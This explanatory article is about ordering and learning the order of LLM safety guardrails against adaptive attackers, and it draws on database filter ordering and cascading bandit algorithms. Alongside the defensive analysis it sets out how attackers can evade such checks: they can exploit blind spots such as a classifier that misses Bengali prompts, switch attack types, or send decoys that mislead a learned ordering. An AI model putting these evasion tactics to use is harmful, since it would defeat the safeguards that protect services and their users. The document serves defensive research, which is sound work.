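# Learning which AI guardrails to run first when attackers adapt

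## How guardrails are ordered and when the order matters

A guardrail is a test that can block or flag a user's request, a model's answer or an action that an AI agent is about to take. Companies put guardrails around large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, because training alone does not prevent every misuse. Some users write jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model past its own refusals. Others hide instructions in a web page or an email that the model will later process, which is called prompt injection. An AI service often has several guardrails that differ in their strengths and in how much time and computing power they need, so someone has to decide which ones to run and which to run first.

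Engineers usually set the order of guardrails by hand. A service could also learn the order from past detections, by first running whichever check has caught the most attacks. But attackers can watch what gets through and change what they send.

### The guardrail stack

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey and benchmark of jailbreak defences, divides guardrails by technique. Rule-based guardrails match text against fixed patterns such as keywords. Model-based ones use a trained classifier or a statistical measure, and LLM-based ones use a language model to assess the text. A typical stack for an LLM service has four layers: pattern rules, a small classifier, a larger model trained for safety, and a general-purpose LLM instructed to act as a judge.

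The layers differ greatly in speed. *Send a SCOUT First* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts a keyword scanner at well under a millisecond (ms) and a call to an LLM judge at about 1.5 seconds, roughly 10,000 times as long. Purpose-built classifiers fall in between. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a production guardrail that emits a single allow-or-block token, with a median delay of 19 to 25 ms and a target of under 100 ms for 90% of calls. That delay is short compared with the time a model needs to write an answer. In *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Abdulkadir, 2025), a small harmfulness classifier placed behind an open model took about 0.1 seconds per exchange, while the model took 7 to 9 seconds.

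Checks that need little compute usually run first. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreak defences, advises services to start with rules or light output checks and keep stronger, slower methods for high-risk uses. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a similar order in areas such as biology and self-harm, where small, fast classifiers pick out the relevant content and a slower reasoning model then reviews it. Even so, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of all computing power in some of OpenAI's launches.

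The resources needed to run a guardrail are sometimes irrelevant to ordering. *NRT-Bench* (2026), a test of LLM agents that operate simulated control rooms, has ten optional guardrails in a fixed, hand-set order. The check on where a message came from precedes the classifier, which precedes the policy rules. No order can stop an action that never reaches a check. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 routes by which an agent's action can take effect, and five of them bypass every kind of control in the study except one inside the operating system's kernel.

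### When a request must pass every check

Suppose a request gets through only if all the checks allow it, and the service stops as soon as one of them blocks it. Stopping the sequence once the matter is settled is an early exit. Under this rule the order has no effect on what gets caught, because a request that any one check would block ends up blocked wherever that check stands. (This assumes that the checks leave the text alone. Some guardrails paraphrase or scramble a prompt to break an attack, and a check placed after one of those works on different text.)

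What the order does change is the cost, and there is an exact rule for keeping it low. Paranjape, Mandal and Sun (2026), in *Optimality of Sequential Filtering Under Independent Cost and Selectivity Models*, give each filter a cost *c* and a probability *p* that an item passes it. A later filter runs only on the items that survived the earlier ones, so the average cost per item is

c₁ + p₁c₂ + p₁p₂c₃ + …

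Expected cost is lowest when the filters run in increasing order of *c*/(1 − *p*), where *c* is a filter's cost and *p* is the probability that an input passes it. For two neighbouring filters, A and B, the expected cost is c_A + p_A·c_B if A runs first and c_B + p_B·c_A if B does. A should therefore run first exactly when its ratio is smaller, and swapping neighbours that are out of order until none remain gives the best order overall. Running the lowest-cost filter first is only a rule of thumb, because a higher-cost filter that rejects much more can belong ahead of it. The proof assumes that the filters' results are independent of each other and that the pass probabilities stay constant, but attackers who adapt would break the second assumption.

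In simulations with 50 filters and 500 runs, neither cheapest-first nor most-selective-first ever beat the ratio rule. Those filters rejected up to 60% of the inputs that reached them, whereas guardrails on a public service block almost none, because almost all users are harmless. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the final version of an Anthropic jailbreak defence flagged 0.05% of production traffic in a trial.

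If a stack has four checks that take 1, 5, 20 and 100 ms and run one after another, a harmless request has to pass them all, which takes 126 ms in any order. Suppose 1% of requests are attacks. In the best case, the 1 ms check runs first and catches every attack, so each attack takes 1 ms to block. In the worst case, only the last check catches them, so each takes 126 ms. The difference is 125 ms per attack, or 1.25 ms per request on average, which is about 1% of the average checking time.

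The ratio rule still gives the right order here, but the time saved is tiny. Suppose the 5 ms check rejects 0.1% of requests and the 20 ms check rejects 0.8%. Their ratios are 5,000 and 2,500, so the slower check should go first, which cuts the pair's average time from 24.98 ms to 24.96 ms. Running all four checks at the same time would save far more, because a harmless request would wait 100 ms instead of 126 ms.

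An attacker who works out the order of the checks can make the service waste time by sending attacks that only the last check catches. The waste grows with the number of attacks, and when they make up 10% of traffic, the gap between the best and worst order grows to 12.5 ms per request. No extra attacks get through, however. For a stack of this kind, learning which order to use is hardly worth the effort.

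### When some checks are skipped

The order matters when a request can get through without meeting every check. One common reason is a monitoring budget, which limits the number of checks, alerts or expensive reviews. If there is time for only one check out of four, putting a check first means the other three don't run.

The other reason is that an early check can allow an exchange and skip the later checks, and the large AI companies rely on this. An intermediate version of the Anthropic defence was a cascade, in which a small classifier screened every exchange and passed only the roughly 10% it flagged to a classifier that used about three times as much compute. For each unit of compute used by the first stage, the second therefore used about 0.3, which fits the finding of Cunningham and colleagues that the first stage accounted for about 77% of the total. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*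 (2026) describes a similar design for biological, chemical and cyber misuse. Fast classifiers decide whether a conversation touches one of these subjects, and a reasoning model examines it only if a classifier flags it.

An attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second. Anthropic's engineers therefore set the first stage to flag the vast majority of known attacks, which also produces many false alarms for the second stage to clear. This seems to have worked, since paid testers found serious weaknesses at nearly the same rate in the two-stage cascade (5 in 569,000 queries) as in an earlier single classifier that examined everything (2 in 226,000). The comparison is rough because there were so few cases, and the testers needed less time per weakness against the cascade.

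A cascade of this type blocks only the exchanges that both stages flag, so swapping the stages would not change what it blocks. Order matters when the first check's verdict is final whether it blocks or allows the exchange. In the "tool" category of the prompt injection benchmark that Zhang and colleagues built, the GPT-4o judge missed 21% of the attacks, while a small classifier called DeBERTa missed none. On attacks with better-hidden instructions, DeBERTa missed 36% and the judge missed 14%. A service that lets the first verdict stand will therefore let through more of one kind of attack or the other, depending on which detector it runs first.

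The paper's own system, SCOUT, chooses detectors for each request instead of running them in a fixed order. It finds the ten most similar of 400 stored examples and uses a small language model to predict which detectors will classify the request correctly. The light detectors that look reliable run in parallel and vote, weighted by their records. If they disagree too much, SCOUT runs the judge. SCOUT missed 6.3% of attacks, compared with 9.0% for a cascade of the same detectors without the prediction step and 11.8% for the judge alone, and it took about 60% as long as the judge. But it also blocked 7.2% of harmless requests, compared with 2.1% for the judge. The benchmark has only 450 samples, but the gap between SCOUT and the plain cascade comes from the choice of detectors, since both used the same pool.

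### Learning the order with a bandit algorithm

The standard tool for learning such choices while the system is running is a bandit algorithm. It repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, and receives only the result of the arm it chose. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) covers work in which the arms are different LLMs and the algorithm learns which one should answer a query. For guardrails, an arm is a check or an order of checks, and the reward is a detection.

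The algorithm learns about an option only by trying it, so it must sometimes explore, which means choosing an option to learn about it even though another looks better at the moment. This can expose users to poor options. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) replayed recorded results from 11 companies that host the same open model. One performed disastrously, scoring 56% on school mathematics problems. A bandit algorithm that took price into account came close to the best single provider within hundreds of queries. It avoided the disastrous provider partly by luck, because that provider was also expensive. Had it been cheap, an algorithm that initially assumes every option is good would have sent users there before discovering the problem. With guardrails, trying a poor check in place of a good one lets attacks through. But a check that rarely runs provides little evidence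 of how well it works, a problem known as starvation.

Researchers score bandit algorithms by regret, the gap between the learner's result and that of the best fixed option on the same sequence of events. If using the best single check every time would have caught 700 out of 1,000 attacks and the learner caught 660, the regret is 40. Some algorithms, such as Exp3, keep regret low even when an opponent picks the rewards. But regret compares both results on the same 1,000 attacks, and attackers who react to the defence might have sent different ones if that single check had always been running.

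### Attackers who adapt and attackers who don't

An oblivious attacker behaves the same way whatever the defender does. Someone who pastes in a jailbreak from a public forum is close to oblivious. An adaptive attacker changes behaviour based on the defender's past choices.

OpenAI similarly separated fixed attacks from adaptive ones when it tested the safety of GPT-6 Astra. The first test used a fixed set of jailbreak prompts that other models had written to defeat earlier GPT versions. The second used attackers that probed the model over several turns and adjusted to its answers, and the model got credit for a series of attempts only if it resisted all of them.

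Wang and colleagues also tested both adaptive attacks and attacks written in advance. X-Teaming, an adaptive attack that unfolds over a conversation, succeeded at least 85% of the time against every guardrail except one, where it succeeded 64% of the time. ActorAttack, which also takes several turns but uses prompts written in advance, mostly succeeded between 11% and 23% of the time. Adaptation does not explain the whole gap. X-Teaming was much stronger against the underlying model even with no guardrail, succeeding 91% of the time compared with 23% for ActorAttack, and some other adaptive attacks in the same test did badly.

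These attackers respond to a model's answers. When the order of the checks is learned, an attacker can also exploit the defender's changing choice of which checks to run. The attacker does not need to know the algorithm, and only has to notice that one kind of attack has begun to get through more often.

Searches of preprints up to December 2026 found no system that orders LLM guardrails with a bandit algorithm and tests the result on adaptive attackers. SCOUT comes closest, but it uses a stored set of examples and does not learn from live detections. Zhang and colleagues also report that they did not evaluate attackers who target its routing. *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses a bandit algorithm within a safety check. The arms are the possible labels for a text, and the algorithm sets how many times to query an LLM before choosing one. If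 the budget runs out first, the case goes to a more specialised reviewer. The algorithm does not change the order of the checks. Abdulkadir used an optimiser to search 48 combinations of safety prompts and filter settings, but only before deployment and against fixed sets of prompts.

### An example with two checks

In a small example of the problem, a service has two checks and can run only one on each request. Attacks come in two types, X and Y.

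| | Share of attacks today | Check A catches | Check B catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type X | 80% | 90% | none |
| Type Y | 20% | none | 60% |

Blind spots as complete as these do occur. Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, flagged every one of 1,000 hand-written jailbreaks in the tests by Wang and colleagues and not one of 315 harmful prompts in Bengali. (Little harm came of it there, because the model behind the classifier refused most of the Bengali prompts itself.)

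With today's mix of attacks, running check A on everything stops 72% of them and running check B on everything stops 12%, so a learner that counts detections will increasingly choose A. Attackers then have a strong incentive to switch to type Y attacks, which A never catches.

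## Reordering filters in data streams: A-Greedy

Database researchers studied how to learn the order of checks long before LLM guardrails existed. In their version, a stream of records passes through a set of filters, and the system outputs only the records that every filter keeps. The order therefore affects the amount of work but not the output, as in a guardrail stack where a request must pass every check. *Adaptive Ordering of Pipelined Stream Filters* (Babu, Motwani and colleagues, 2004) presents A-Greedy, an algorithm that adjusts the order while the stream is running.

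In one of the paper's examples, an internet provider wants to know how much traffic has passed through all four of its routers in the last ten minutes. When a packet appears at router 1, the system looks for it in the recent records of the other three routers and stops as soon as one of them has no match. If router 1 shares little traffic with router 2, checking router 2's records first rules out most packets in one step. The best order changes as traffic patterns change.

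### The rule for independent filters

Filters are independent if whether one drops a record doesn't affect the probability that another does. The best order for independent filters is found by dividing each filter's drop probability by its running time and starting with the highest result. This is the ratio rule from the previous section with the ratio inverted. Hellerstein and Stonebraker (1993), in *Predicate Migration*, applied it to database queries and credited it to W. E. Smith's 1956 work on job scheduling. In one of their tests, a slow filter measured snow cover in satellite images, while two fast ones checked the week and channel numbers. Running the fast filters first cut the query time from over 20 minutes to about 3 seconds.

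Here is an example with three independent filters:

| Filter | Cost per record | Share of records dropped | Share dropped ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 ms | 10% | 0.10 |
| B | 4 ms | 60% | 0.15 |
| C | 10 ms | 80% | 0.08 |

The rule gives the order B, A, C. Every record goes through B, 40% go on to A, and 36% reach C, so the average time per record is 4 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.36 × 10 = 8 ms. Running the fastest filter first (A, B, C) takes 8.2 ms, and starting with the filter that drops the most records (C, B, A) takes 10.88 ms.

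Comparing two neighbouring filters shows why the rule works. If A runs just before B, B has 10% fewer records to process, which saves 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 ms per record. If B runs just before A, A has 60% fewer, which saves 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 ms, so B should go first. Their order doesn't affect C, because the same records survive both filters either way. Any filters that ran earlier would shrink both savings by the same factor.

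As the previous section explained, repeating such swaps leads to the best order overall. Starting from C, B, A, swapping C and B reduces the time from 10.88 to 8.08 ms, and then swapping C and A reduces it to 8 ms. Every other starting order leads to B, A, C in the same way, so no order is faster.

### Why correlated filters break the rule

Real filters often overlap. Babu and colleagues give an extreme case in which the records are numbers from 1 to 100, all equally common. With ten filters, nine are identical and keep the numbers up to 49, dropping the other 51%. The tenth keeps the numbers from 50 up and drops 49%. All ten take the same time to run, so the rule puts the tenth filter last.

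But once one of the nine identical filters has run, the other eight have nothing left to drop, while the tenth would drop everything that remains. A record goes through 5.41 filters on average if the tenth filter runs last, and 1.49 if it runs second.

A filter's usefulness depends on the share it drops *of the records that earlier filters let through*. Two guardrails could easily catch many of the same attacks, for example if both are classifiers trained on the same public collection of jailbreaks. Each would do well when tested alone, but the second would add little after the first.

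A greedy method takes the overlap into account by choosing one filter at a time. It puts the filter with the highest ratio of drop probability to cost first. It then works out the ratios again using only the records that the first filter keeps, puts the best remaining filter second, and so on. The resulting order satisfies a condition that Babu and colleagues call the greedy invariant. For every position *i* and every filter at a later position *j*,

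d(i | i−1) / tᵢ ≥ d(j | i−1) / tⱼ

where d(j | i−1) is the probability that the filter at position *j* drops a record that the first *i* − 1 filters all kept, and tⱼ is that filter's average time per record.

Eight filters have 1,024 of these conditional drop probabilities, too many to track continuously. Checking whether the current order meets the condition requires only 35 of them, but a new order may depend on others, and no one can tell in advance which ones.

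### How A-Greedy works

A-Greedy solves this problem by keeping a sample of raw results from which it can calculate any drop rate it needs. Normally, processing stops when a filter drops a record. For a small random share of dropped records (1% by default in the experiments), A-Greedy runs the remaining filters too and stores a row showing which filters drop the record. The sample holds only the latest 1,000 rows, so new results gradually replace old ones. A-Greedy doesn't need to sample the records that get through, because every filter has already run on them.

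The table below shows a made-up sample of 100 dropped records for three filters with equal costs, before and after a change in the stream.

| Filters that would drop the record | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50 | 0 |
| A only | 10 | 0 |
| A and C | 0 | 60 |
| B only | 5 | 5 |
| C only | 35 | 35 |

Before the change, A drops 60 of these records, B drops 55 and C drops 35, so A goes first. Of the 40 records that A keeps, C drops 35 and B drops only 5. The greedy order is therefore A, C, B, even though B drops more records than C overall.

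A system that counted only actual drops would not detect the change, because A still drops 60 records, C still drops 35 of the remaining 40, and B still drops the last 5. But the extra runs show that C would now drop 95 of the 100 records if it went first.

A-Greedy compares these counts whenever the sample changes. To avoid switching back and forth between nearly equal filters, it reorders them only when the earlier filter's ratio falls below 90% of a later one's. Here it swaps A and C, then counts drops again among the five records that C keeps. B drops all five and A drops none, so B moves up to second. The new order (C, B, A) reduces the average number of filters run per dropped record from 1.45 to 1.05.

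Some newer query engines skip the extra runs. *Velox* describes an engine built at Meta that scores each filter by the time it takes divided by one plus the number of records it drops, then runs the filter with the lowest score first. The developer adriangb proposed a similar method for the Apache DataFusion engine in June 2026. It was 2.85 times as fast on a benchmark with five slow text searches, where the most useful one came last, but it made little overall difference on standard benchmarks. Both methods measure a filter only on the records that reach it, so both would keep A first in the example.

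### The guarantee and its price

Once the stream stabilizes, A-Greedy reaches an order that takes at most four times as much processing as the best one. The bound is tighter for small numbers of filters (2.35 times for 20 filters), and the 90% threshold loosens it slightly. In the experiments, A-Greedy usually found the best order.

The guarantee holds only while the mix of incoming records, the mix that gets through any given set of filters, and the average time each filter takes all stay constant. It puts no limit on processing time while any of these is changing. Someone who altered the stream every time the filter order settled could keep the system outside the guarantee indefinitely.

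The extra runs also take time, so Babu and colleagues tested three variants that do less work but either adapt more slowly or can end up with a worse order.

| Method | Extra filters run on a sampled record | Order on a stable stream | Reaction to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Greedy | All that remain | At most 4 times the best cost | Fast |
| Sweep | At most one, in rotation | Same guarantee as A-Greedy | Slow |
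| Independent | All that remain, but on fewer records | Best if filters are independent, otherwise possibly far worse | Fast |
| LocalSwaps | Only the next one | Can get stuck on a poor order | Slow |

The tests used artificial filters that each dropped half of all records by default, with pairs of filters that agreed 80% of the time. A-Greedy processed records faster than Independent throughout, and the gap widened as the number of filters grew. With three filters and a 1% sample, the extra runs took less than 1% of the processing time. With eight filters and a 5% sample, they took 13%. Total overhead reached about 25% in a test where four of the eight filters took 100 times as long to run as the others.

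Whether A-Greedy's extra overhead was worthwhile depended on how often the stream changed. In one test, the researchers randomly reshuffled the drop rates of eight filters at regular intervals. With a reshuffle every 100,000 records, A-Greedy finished sooner than Sweep, which spent too long using outdated orders. With a reshuffle every million records, Sweep had enough time to adapt, and its lower overhead made it faster.

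Extra runs are a bigger problem when each filter is a call to an LLM. In *Larch*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) studied database queries whose filters are yes-or-no questions that an LLM answers about a document. Two earlier methods begin by running the filters on 5% of the documents to estimate how often each filter rejects one. In a test on 973 government report summaries, only about 1% of documents passed all the filters in a typical query. The sampling used more tokens (the units of text that an LLM processes) than the better order saved, so both methods used 42.5 million tokens, compared with 36.7 million without reordering.

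The best version of Larch used 34.5 million tokens. It trains a small model on answers the query already produces, then uses that model to predict which filters will reject each document. This avoids gathering training answers beforehand, but a filter that usually runs last produces few new answers to learn from.

### Applying the method to guardrails

A-Greedy saves time only on records that some filter drops, and most guardrail traffic is harmless. In the example with ten filters, every record gets dropped, and moving the tenth filter to second place cuts the number of filter runs by 72%. If 99% of the records passed all ten filters, the same move would save only 0.4%. In tests by Babu and colleagues, the order also made little difference when filters dropped few records.

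The sampling method is more useful for guardrails than the reordering. A check that runs late in the stack has few chances to block anything, so it can look worthless. Running it on requests that an earlier check has already blocked shows what it would have caught, and this adds very little work when harmless requests go through every check anyway. If the stack blocks 0.05% of traffic, running all the checks on every blocked request adds at most about 0.05% to the total work. Sampling only 1% of blocked requests would save little, and the stack would have to process 200 million requests to collect 1,000 rows, compared with 2 million if every blocked request were included.

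This no longer works if the service skips some checks on requests it allows, because a sample of blocked requests would never include the attacks that got through. The service would have to run the skipped checks on some allowed requests too. For example, it could set an exploration floor, a minimum share of traffic on which every check runs regardless of its past results. This would take many extra checks, though, because nearly all allowed requests are harmless. If one in 1,000 is an attack, the service must run the skipped checks on about 1,000 requests to learn from a single attack.

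A-Greedy also assumes that, although the stream can change, nobody changes it in response to the filter order. *Algorithms for Distributional and Adversarial Pipelined Filter Ordering Problems* (Condon, Deshpande and colleagues, 2009) analyses a version with an opponent but no learning. The opponent chooses which filter will drop a record, knowing how the defender picks the order but not the outcome of any random draw. If the order is fixed and every filter takes the same amount of computation, the opponent chooses the last one. With four filters, the defender then runs all four when the right one alone would have been enough. A random order reduces this to 2.5 filters on average.

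The opponent in that model can only waste the defender's time, but attacks can also get through when the defender has time for only one check per request. If each attack can be detected by only one of four equally slow checks, an opponent who knows that the defender always runs the same check can get every attack through. If the defender picks one of the four at random, three out of four attacks still get through on average.

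## Learning an order from the first detection: cascading bandits

A-Greedy gets its evidence by running filters that the system could have skipped. A cascading bandit learns from normal operation, where the sequence stops at the first detection and the results of any later checks remain unknown. Computer scientists developed these algorithms for search engines, which have the same gap in their evidence.

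### The cascade model

A search engine shows each user a short list of pages. In the cascade model, the user reads the list from top to bottom, clicks the first attractive page and stops. The click shows that the user rejected every page above it, but gives no information about the pages below it. Kveton, Szepesvári and colleagues turned this into a learning problem in *Cascading Bandits* (2015). The search engine repeatedly chooses K pages out of L and learns from the clicks.

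A guardrail stack with early exit produces the same kind of feedback. Suppose a service has time for three of its ten checks on each request. If the second check blocks the request, the first found nothing and the third never runs, so its result is unknown. *Near-Optimal Regret for Efficient Stochastic Combinatorial Semi-Bandits* (2025) uses the term "disjunctive" for sequences that stop at the first success. Its regret bound gets worse as the chance of reaching the end of the list shrinks, because a first check that often blocks requests leaves little evidence about the later ones.

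The model gives each page a fixed probability of attracting a user, independent of the other pages. For checks with detection rates w₁ to w_K, the probability that at least one of them catches an attack is

1 − (1 − w₁)(1 − w₂)…(1 − w_K)

This is the same in any order. The best list therefore contains the K checks with the highest detection rates, and their order affects only how much the learner finds out.

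### Ranking checks by an optimistic estimate

The simpler of the two algorithms that Kveton and colleagues propose, CascadeUCB1, gives each check a score:

share of attacks caught + √(1.5 ln *t* / *s*)

Here *t* is the number of rounds so far and *s* is the number of times the check has run. The second term is an uncertainty bonus that shrinks as evidence about the check builds up. The total is an upper confidence bound, a value that the true detection rate is unlikely to exceed. The algorithm runs the K checks with the highest bounds.

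In the example below, a service has three checks and time for two of them. It has faced 100 attacks so far.

| Check | Times run | Attacks caught | Share caught | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 54 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| B | 40 | 16 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| C | 10 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 1.03 |

The service runs C and then A on the next attack, even though C has the worst record, because ten runs are too few to rule C out. If C keeps catching one attack in five, its score drops below B's after about ten more runs, and B replaces it. The bonus of an unused check rises slowly as *t* grows, so the service will try C again later.

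Kveton and colleagues prove that the expected regret after *n* rounds is at most

Σ (12 / Δ) ln *n* + (π²/3) L

The sum covers the checks that don't belong in the best list, and Δ is the gap between such a check's detection rate and the lowest rate in the best list. If the true rates in the example are 60%, 40% and 20%, only C is left out and Δ is 0.2. Always running A and B would catch about 7,600 out of 10,000 attacks, and the learner would catch at most about 560 fewer. Over a million attacks, the maximum shortfall rises only to about 840. Some logarithmic growth is unavoidable, because any algorithm that works across all problems of this kind has to keep retesting the weaker options.

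An algorithm can learn more by putting the lowest score first. When Kveton and colleagues reversed the usual highest-first order, regret was lower in 17 of 18 comparisons. With 16 items and a list of eight, it fell from 575 to 181 over 100,000 rounds. Search users might dislike seeing the least promising page first, but users of an AI service never see the order of the checks. A service that can spare the extra time could run the least certain check first and get more evidence without losing detections.

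### When most requests are harmless

The example counts only attacks, but a real service can't tell an attack that got through from a harmless request, so it has to count all requests. If 1% of requests are attacks, the three detection rates fall to 0.6%, 0.4% and 0.2%. The bound for CascadeUCB1 then allows about 83,000 lost detections over a million requests, which guarantees nothing because those requests contain only 10,000 attacks.

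The other algorithm, CascadeKL-UCB, uses a confidence bound that is tighter for rates close to zero. The leading term of its regret bound is about 510 lost detections in this case. It had less than half the regret of CascadeUCB1 in every simulation that Kveton and colleagues ran with both algorithms.

Harmless traffic also undermines the assumption that checks are independent. Suppose A runs first on a million requests and catches 6,000 of the 10,000 attacks. B then runs on the remaining 994,000 requests and catches 1,600 of the 4,000 remaining attacks, so it flags only 0.16% of the requests it examines. C would flag 0.2% if it ran first. The learner could therefore rank C above B, although B catches 40% of the attacks it examines and C would catch only 20%. A-Greedy avoids this mistake by comparing filters on the same records.

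Adaptive attackers make the problem worse. Two independent checks that each catch 90% of attacks would together catch 99%. But if attackers keep the attacks that get past the first check, those attacks may also get past the second.

### Adding the cost of each check

CascadeUCB1 always fills all K places, whatever the checks cost. Zhou, Gan and colleagues (2018), in *Cost-aware Cascading Bandits*, remove the fixed limit and charge for each check instead. The learner earns 1 for a detection and pays for every check it ran. If θ is a check's detection rate and *c* its average cost, the expected net reward is

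(θ₁ − c₁) + (1 − θ₁)(θ₂ − c₂) + (1 − θ₁)(1 − θ₂)(θ₃ − c₃) + …

If the learner knows all the rates and costs, the best policy is to rank the checks by θ/*c* and leave out any with a ratio below 1. The ranking is the cost ratio rule from the previous section. The cut-off is new, and is needed because this service may skip checks.

| Check | Detection rate | Cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.30 | 2.0 |
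| B | 0.4 | 0.10 | 4.0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 |

Running B then A earns 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.48 per attack, compared with 0.42 for A then B. Adding C at the end lowers the result to 0.468. Costs are fractions of the value of stopping one attack. If only 1% of requests were attacks, B would be worth running only if it cost less than 0.4% of that value per request.

Zhou and colleagues' learning algorithm, CC-UCB, has to estimate the detection rates and costs from the checks it runs. It starts by running every check once. In each later round, it raises each estimated rate by a margin and lowers each estimated cost by the same margin. It then selects every check whose ratio of adjusted rate to adjusted cost exceeds 1, runs them from the highest ratio down until one detects something, and updates its estimates for the checks that ran.

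The regret of CC-UCB grows at most in proportion to ln *T*, where *T* is the number of rounds, and no consistently good algorithm can achieve slower growth. But the constants in these upper and lower bounds can differ greatly. For check C in the example, the upper bound is about 2,400 ln *T* and the lower bound is about 7 ln *T*.

Putting worthwhile checks in the wrong order adds only a limited amount of regret, however long the algorithm runs. Those checks run so often that the algorithm soon estimates their ratios accurately. Most of the long-term regret comes from retesting checks that fall below the cut-off.

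It helps that engineers can measure guardrails' running times in advance. In a simulation with six options, three of them worth using, regret after 100,000 rounds was 353 when the algorithm knew the average cost (for guardrails, the running time) and 1,445 when it had to learn it.

### False positives

The algorithms so far treat every flag as a real detection. Kaluguri and Karamchandani (2026), in *Cascading Bandits with Noisy Observations*, study the case where some flags are wrong. Their sequence stops at the first flag, and the learner then finds out whether it was correct. A false alarm earns no reward and prevents the later checks from running. To penalize delay, the reward for a correct flag can also shrink the further down the list it comes.

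In a comparable guardrail stack, each check might look for a different problem, such as prompt injection or malware. The first check to flag a conversation sends it to a reviewer, who looks only for the problem that check reported. If the flag is a false alarm, the review is wasted and any real problem that a later check would have found goes unnoticed.

The simplest way to build a list is to give each check a score based on its own record and then sort by it. Kaluguri and Karamchandani worked out when this gives the best list:

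| | No cost for delay | Cost for delay |
|---|---|---|
| No false positives | Choose the checks that flag most often; order is irrelevant | Choose and order by how often each check flags |
| Some false positives | No score works for choosing; order by the share of flags that are correct | No score works for choosing or ordering |

If all checks have the same error rates, however, the same ranking works for both choosing and ordering them, even with false positives.

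When checks can raise false positives and delay isn't penalised, the ordering rule comes from comparing adjacent checks. Let *r* be the probability that a check flags correctly and *g* the probability that it doesn't flag at all. Running A before B gives an expected reward of r_A + g_A·r_B, and the reverse order gives r_B + g_B·r_A. A should therefore go first if a larger share of its flags are correct, which means r_A/(1 − g_A) > r_B/(1 − g_B).

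Choosing the checks is harder, as a small example shows. A service has three checks and room for two:

| Check | Correct flags | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| D | 40% | none |
| E | 60% | 20% |
| F, version 1 | 50% | none |
| F, version 2 | 70% | 20% |

With version 1 of F, the best list is F and then E, which earns 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80. Replacing E with D would earn only 0.70. With version 2, the best list is D and then F, which earns 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.82, and replacing D with E would earn only 0.76. The choice between D and E therefore depends on F, although neither D nor E has changed. E's false alarms do no harm in last place because there are no later checks for them to cut off. Version 2 of F is a better choice for last place, so the service needs a check with few false alarms before it.

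If delay also carries a penalty, the best order of two checks can depend on the rest of the list. Near the start, a false alarm cuts off many later chances, so it matters more that flags are correct. Near the end, a false alarm cuts off fewer chances, so the check that makes more correct flags should go first. In one of Kaluguri and Karamchandani's examples, the list includes all five options, and changing one reverses the best order of two others.

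The DP-UCB algorithm makes optimistic estimates of *r* and *g*, then uses dynamic programming to find the best list for those estimates. Its regret grows logarithmically, or stays below a constant if the list includes every option. With a delay penalty, each extra option more than doubles the computation, which is manageable for ten guardrails but not for hundreds.

Kaluguri and Karamchandani tested DP-UCB on five small LLMs that classified headlines about gold prices, each paired with a judge model that accepted or rejected its answers. The judges wrongly accepted between 4% and 35% of incorrect answers. Over a million rounds, algorithms that sorted by simple scores kept losing reward at a steady rate, while DP-UCB's losses slowed. After every acceptance, DP-UCB learned whether the answer was correct. To get the same feedback, a guardrail service would need someone to verify each flag, and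 this would still miss attacks that no check flagged.

### When attackers change the detection rates

All these guarantees assume that detection rates stay constant. An attacker who switches to a different kind of attack changes those rates, and standard cascading algorithms can then keep missing detections at a steady rate. *Cascading Non-Stationary Bandits* (Li and de Rijke, 2019) proposes two algorithms for changing rates. One gradually reduces the weight of past observations, and the other uses only a window of recent ones. If a check hasn't run for a while, its old results count for less or not at all, and its bonus grows until the algorithm tries it again.

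With Υ abrupt changes in *n* rounds, regret under the window method grows roughly in proportion to √(*n*Υ). The recommended window length is 2√(*n* ln *n* / Υ). For a million rounds, this is about 2,350 rounds with ten changes and about 235 with 1,000. The designer has to know the number of changes in advance to use this formula, but the attacker decides that number. If attackers switch every 100 rounds, Υ grows in proportion to *n* and so does the regret bound, so the algorithm's average regret per round may never fall to zero.

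### Misleading detections

Attackers can also distort the learned order by feeding the learner misleading results. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions*, give an example from online advertising. A bot repeatedly searches for terms that bring up a rival's ad and then ignores it, so the ad looks unattractive and the search engine shows it less often. With guardrails, an attacker could send decoys that one check catches easily, making that check look more useful than it is.

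In the earlier two-check example, the service runs either A, which catches 90% of type X attacks and no others, or B, which catches 60% of type Y attacks and no others. Suppose attackers care only about type Y and send one type X decoy with each real attack. A catches 45% of this mix and B catches 30%, so a learner that counts detections will settle on A and let every real attack through. A has the higher detection rate whenever attackers send more than two decoys for every three real attacks.

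All the recorded results in this example are correct. A does catch more attacks, so the learner has low regret even though it misses all the attacks that matter.

Research on corrupted feedback deals with a narrower threat, in which the true detection rates stay the same and an attacker falsifies the results of at most C rounds. In the version that Xie and colleagues study, the attacker sees the chosen list and the true results before deciding what to falsify. When the learner knows C, one of their algorithms runs a fast copy and a slow copy of itself. The slow copy handles only one round in C, so on average only about one falsified round reaches it. The fast copy also drops any option that the slow copy rules out. Regret grows in proportion to C.

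*Online Learning to Rank under Corruption* (Ghaffari, Sitaraman and colleagues, 2025) presents M²UCB-V, an algorithm that doesn't need to know C. It runs several versions of a basic algorithm, each designed for a different amount of corruption, and drops those that perform clearly worse. The basic algorithm first tries each option 10C times, which takes 10,000 rounds with ten checks and C = 100.

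The basic algorithm estimates a check's detection rate by randomly dividing its results into blocks and calculating the fraction of blocks with more detections than misses. It then converts this fraction into a detection rate, because the fraction tends to be farther from 50% than the rate itself. For example, if a check catches 60% of attacks, detections outnumber misses in 64.8% of blocks of three.

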